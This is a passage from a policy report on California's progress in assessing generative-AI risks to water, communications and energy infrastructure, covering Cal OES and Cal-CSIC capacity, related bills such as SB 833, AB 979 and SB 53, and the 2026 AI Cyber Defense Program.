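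An assessment could still lead to binding duties if it persuaded the Legislature to impose them. That is close to the order Newsom favored, with evidence first and rules afterward. SB 896 is poorly designed for that purpose because lawmakers, who would write the rules, receive only a summary of the evidence, and Cal OES depends on what companies agree to share. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety protocols and audit reports. Developers became subject to duties separately from any such assessment, when SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes it as requiring large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and Cal OES to set up channels for reporting them.

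## Extending the assessment to water and communications, and acting on it

There is no public sign that Cal OES has finished the water and communications assessments that Newsom ordered in September 2024, or the yearly summaries that SB 896 requires it to send to the Legislature.

| Work | When to expect it | Public trace by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Water assessment | By the end of 2025, on a generous reading of "the coming year" | None found |
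| Communications assessment | "Shortly thereafter" | None found |
| First yearly summary | 2025, the law's first year in force | None found |
| Second yearly summary | 2026 | None found |

General web searches found nothing on the water and communications assessments. California's list of GenAI reports has nothing on either sector, but it also omits the energy analysis, so their absence means little. The searches did not cover the Public Utilities Commission, water agencies and their associations, or news archives, any of which might mention a meeting or survey that Cal OES held for the assessments.

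The main evidence on the summaries is Cal OES's own list of reports to the Legislature. In August 2026, the list had no reports under the heading for that year, but Cal OES may be slow to update the page. The list includes a yearly report on disaster assistance funds for 2024 and 2025 but not the next one, which was due on 1 February 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Report Item 0690-112-0001 of Section 2 of the Budget Act of 2025*. The lack of a summary under 2025 is stronger evidence, because Cal OES did post other reports that year.

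The California Legislature's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) is a monthly list of the reports agencies have submitted, and a summary filed in the usual way should appear there. Cal OES may also never have written one. The law, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets no date for the first summary, and if Cal OES decided that no analysis was "appropriate" yet, it may have concluded that it had nothing to summarize.

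### The size of the water sector

The best public guide to what a water assessment would involve is Cal OES's *Cal-CSIC Outreach Plan to Food and Agriculture, Water and Wastewater Critical Infrastructure* (2024), although it does not mention AI. SB 892, a 2022 law, required Cal OES to work out how to help water, wastewater and food producers improve their cybersecurity. The resulting plan is dated January 2024 and went to the Legislature that June.

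According to the plan, California has about 8,205 public water systems, which can include a church or highway rest stop with its own supply. About 2,856 are community systems, which serve people year-round. The state also has more than 900 wastewater treatment plants. Cal OES describes the sector's cybersecurity management as far more fractured than that of other sectors.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs half a day to screen one water system. Screening all 8,205 would take about 4,100 working days, or more than six years for the three-person team the plan asks for. The community systems alone would take that team about two years. Cal OES would have to choose which systems to study, or study a few typical ones and generalize.

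According to the plan, the largest systems carry the most risk because they are more exposed and an attack on one could do more harm. The choice is still difficult because small and medium-sized systems, which have less money and fewer staff, tend to be more vulnerable. GenAI could make this worse, since an attacker who can have any manual explained in minutes has less reason to ignore a small town with unusual equipment.

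Cal OES wrote that the magnitude of the analysis was "beyond the understanding" of Cal-CSIC and STAC, the two centers Newsom had told to analyze energy, and that they would need outside experts. It expected to spend the first year on research and the next two deciding which organizations to concentrate on. Outreach tailored to those organizations would start only in year four. On that timetable, the water assessment was due before Cal-CSIC would have finished choosing them.

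The plan also needed $810,000 a year for the three staff and a one-time $2 million for a consultant. Cal OES had received funds to write the plan but not to carry it out.

Even less information is available on communications. The SB 892 plan does not cover the sector, and Cal OES's report to the Legislature on Cal-CSIC mentions it mainly as a later addition to a laboratory.

### Cal-CSIC's workload, staff and laboratory

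That report, dated February 2025, has the only known estimate of how much work GenAI creates for the center. Cal OES wrote that existing requirements to analyze GenAI threats would "alone" demand an estimated 200 percent increase in output. It did not name the requirements, but both the 2023 order and SB 896 were in force by then.

A 200 percent increase is a tripling, but it is unclear what Cal OES was counting. Cal-CSIC's intelligence branch issued 111 advisories in the year to June 2024, about two a week. If those are the base, the total would rise to 333, or more than six a week, and GenAI would account for two-thirds of them. The report also includes a figure of 30 "events/products", which would become 90. Advisories are the more likely base, because Cal OES mentions them in the sentence just before the estimate.

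Neither count measures effort well, since an advisory might warn about one software flaw, while a risk analysis of the whole water sector could take months. Still, the branch had little spare capacity. It met every request that year, often by working beyond normal hours.

The state had budgeted for 26 positions at Cal-CSIC in 2023–24. Intelligence analysis is only one of the nine kinds of work they cover, which range from forensics to project management. Cal-CSIC paused hiring in the summer of 2024 while it waited for budget decisions, then resumed, and had filled all but two positions by the time of the report. It almost certainly requested the positions before the 2023 order, since the budget year began two months before the order, so it probably did not have the GenAI work in mind.

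The center also has a laboratory for operational technology, where analysts could test whether an attack works without trying it on a live plant. For example, they could ask a frontier model to write commands for a pump controller, run them on a spare controller, and see whether the pump stops.

In February 2025 the laboratory was only partially operational and could do this work only for energy. A single energy utility had donated the equipment, which was so out of date that staff had to simulate some servers in software. Cal OES wanted to add water and communications but gave no date. Some findings about energy would apply to those sectors because they share some types of equipment, but they would not cover equipment specific to water, such as chlorine dosing systems.

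Cal-CSIC was already using scanning tools to find vulnerable systems in the water sector, and it had produced an intelligence analysis of cyberattacks on the sector before the SB 892 plan. Cal OES does not say whether any of this work informed a GenAI assessment.

### Other state measures against the same risks

California has meanwhile taken or considered several other steps. None of them is known to use a finding from Cal OES's risk analysis.

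| Measure | Legal status | Connection with the risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| SB 833, human oversight of AI | Did not become law | Cites the 2023 order; an early version referred to the SB 896 analysis |
| AB 979, sharing of AI security information | Law since 1 January 2026 | Lawmakers' staff mention the order and SB 896 as background |
| SB 53, reports from AI developers | Law, signed in September 2025 | Shared purpose only |
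| AI Cyber Defense Program | Direction from the Governor, August 2026 | Cites the 2023 order, but not the analysis |

SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, came closest to using the analysis. It would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve any action before the AI took it. Where prior approval would be too disruptive, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. The 2023 order had asked for recommendations on this kind of human control. McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

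An early version of the bill required each agency's yearly AI assessment to coincide with any risk analysis the agency had to do under SB 896. This would have changed very little, because SB 896 requires only Cal OES to do that analysis. The later text omits this requirement. The bill would have covered only state agencies, not city water departments or private power companies. It passed the Senate 37 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters.

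McNerney had already introduced another bill, SB 1011, that February, according to *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). It would require human oversight when utilities use AI in their electricity or gas systems. The bill, still a proposal at that point, covered utilities, which SB 833 left out, but it did not cover water.

Newsom signed AB 979 into law on 3 October 2025, according to Cal OES (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) amends the Government Code section on Cal-CSIC and gives the center until 1 January 2027 to write a "playbook" for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 979* (2025) explains that companies selling AI services to the state will have to report the threats and vulnerabilities they know of in those services. Other organizations may take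 part voluntarily.

The playbook could fill a gap in the risk analysis. AB 979 responds in part to the danger that someone could tamper with an AI system's training data so that, for example, the system no longer recognizes malicious software. The 2023 order's wording could easily miss this and other attacks against AI. But the information that companies share will be confidential, so the public may learn no more from it than from the energy analysis. Cal OES expected the playbook to cost about $713,000 in the first year, including two temporary staff with AI expertise.

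The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives Cal OES a legal right to information from AI companies, which SB 896 did not. Large frontier developers must send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Developers and members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal on Cal OES's page for Cal-CSIC.

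These reports would help anyone analyzing threats to infrastructure, because they may concern models that nobody outside the company has used. But they cover only "internal use", meaning what a developer's own staff and systems do with a model, so the developer need not consider a criminal who uses the released version to attack a water plant. Cal OES does not say whether it will use the reports in its risk analysis.

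The newest measure is the AI Cyber Defense Program, which Newsom announced on 10 August 2026. The California Governor's Office lists three instructions to state agencies:

- set up a program within Cal-CSIC that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents
- give local governments and infrastructure operators better access to advanced defenses, including ones that use AI
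- appoint an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency

The second instruction could help small water systems most, since they can least afford such tools. The announcement gives no budget or deadline and does not mention SB 896. Cal-CSIC's staff may well draw on the energy analysis they were told to write, but nothing public shows that they do. The program also serves a different purpose from an assessment, since it can find and fix a weak password at a pumping station without anyone having estimated how much GenAI adds to the danger.

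### Newer models and less federal help

If the centers finished their analysis on time, in March 2024, it is now almost three years old. The models available to attackers have changed since then, though the equipment in a substation may not have changed much.

When it announced the defense program, the California Governor's Office cited real attacks as well as developers' tests. It wrote that adversaries were using increasingly capable AI systems to carry out attacks more cheaply and effectively. It gave no figures, but if it is right, a 2024 estimate of the skill and money an attacker needs is probably too high.

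The federal government, meanwhile, is reducing the help it gives to states. The Governor's office pointed to a proposed cut of about $707 million, roughly 30%, to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The cut may not have happened, since Oakdale Leader's *AI cyber defense program now under consideration* notes that Congress will decide the agency's budget.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center lost its federal funding in late 2025 and is now moving to paid membership. It had monitored networks and shared threat intelligence for thousands of state and local governments at no direct cost to them. Cal OES is sponsoring free enrollment for California's public bodies, which should include publicly owned water systems.

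The third item on the Governor's list is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which is close to the end of its current funding. The program matters directly for water because Cal OES said that it and the federal Homeland Security Grant Program could help carry out the SB 892 outreach plan. Cal OES had hoped for "some likely small fraction" of a cybersecurity program grant of about $7.6 million. The plan would cost $4.43 million over three years, including the consultant.
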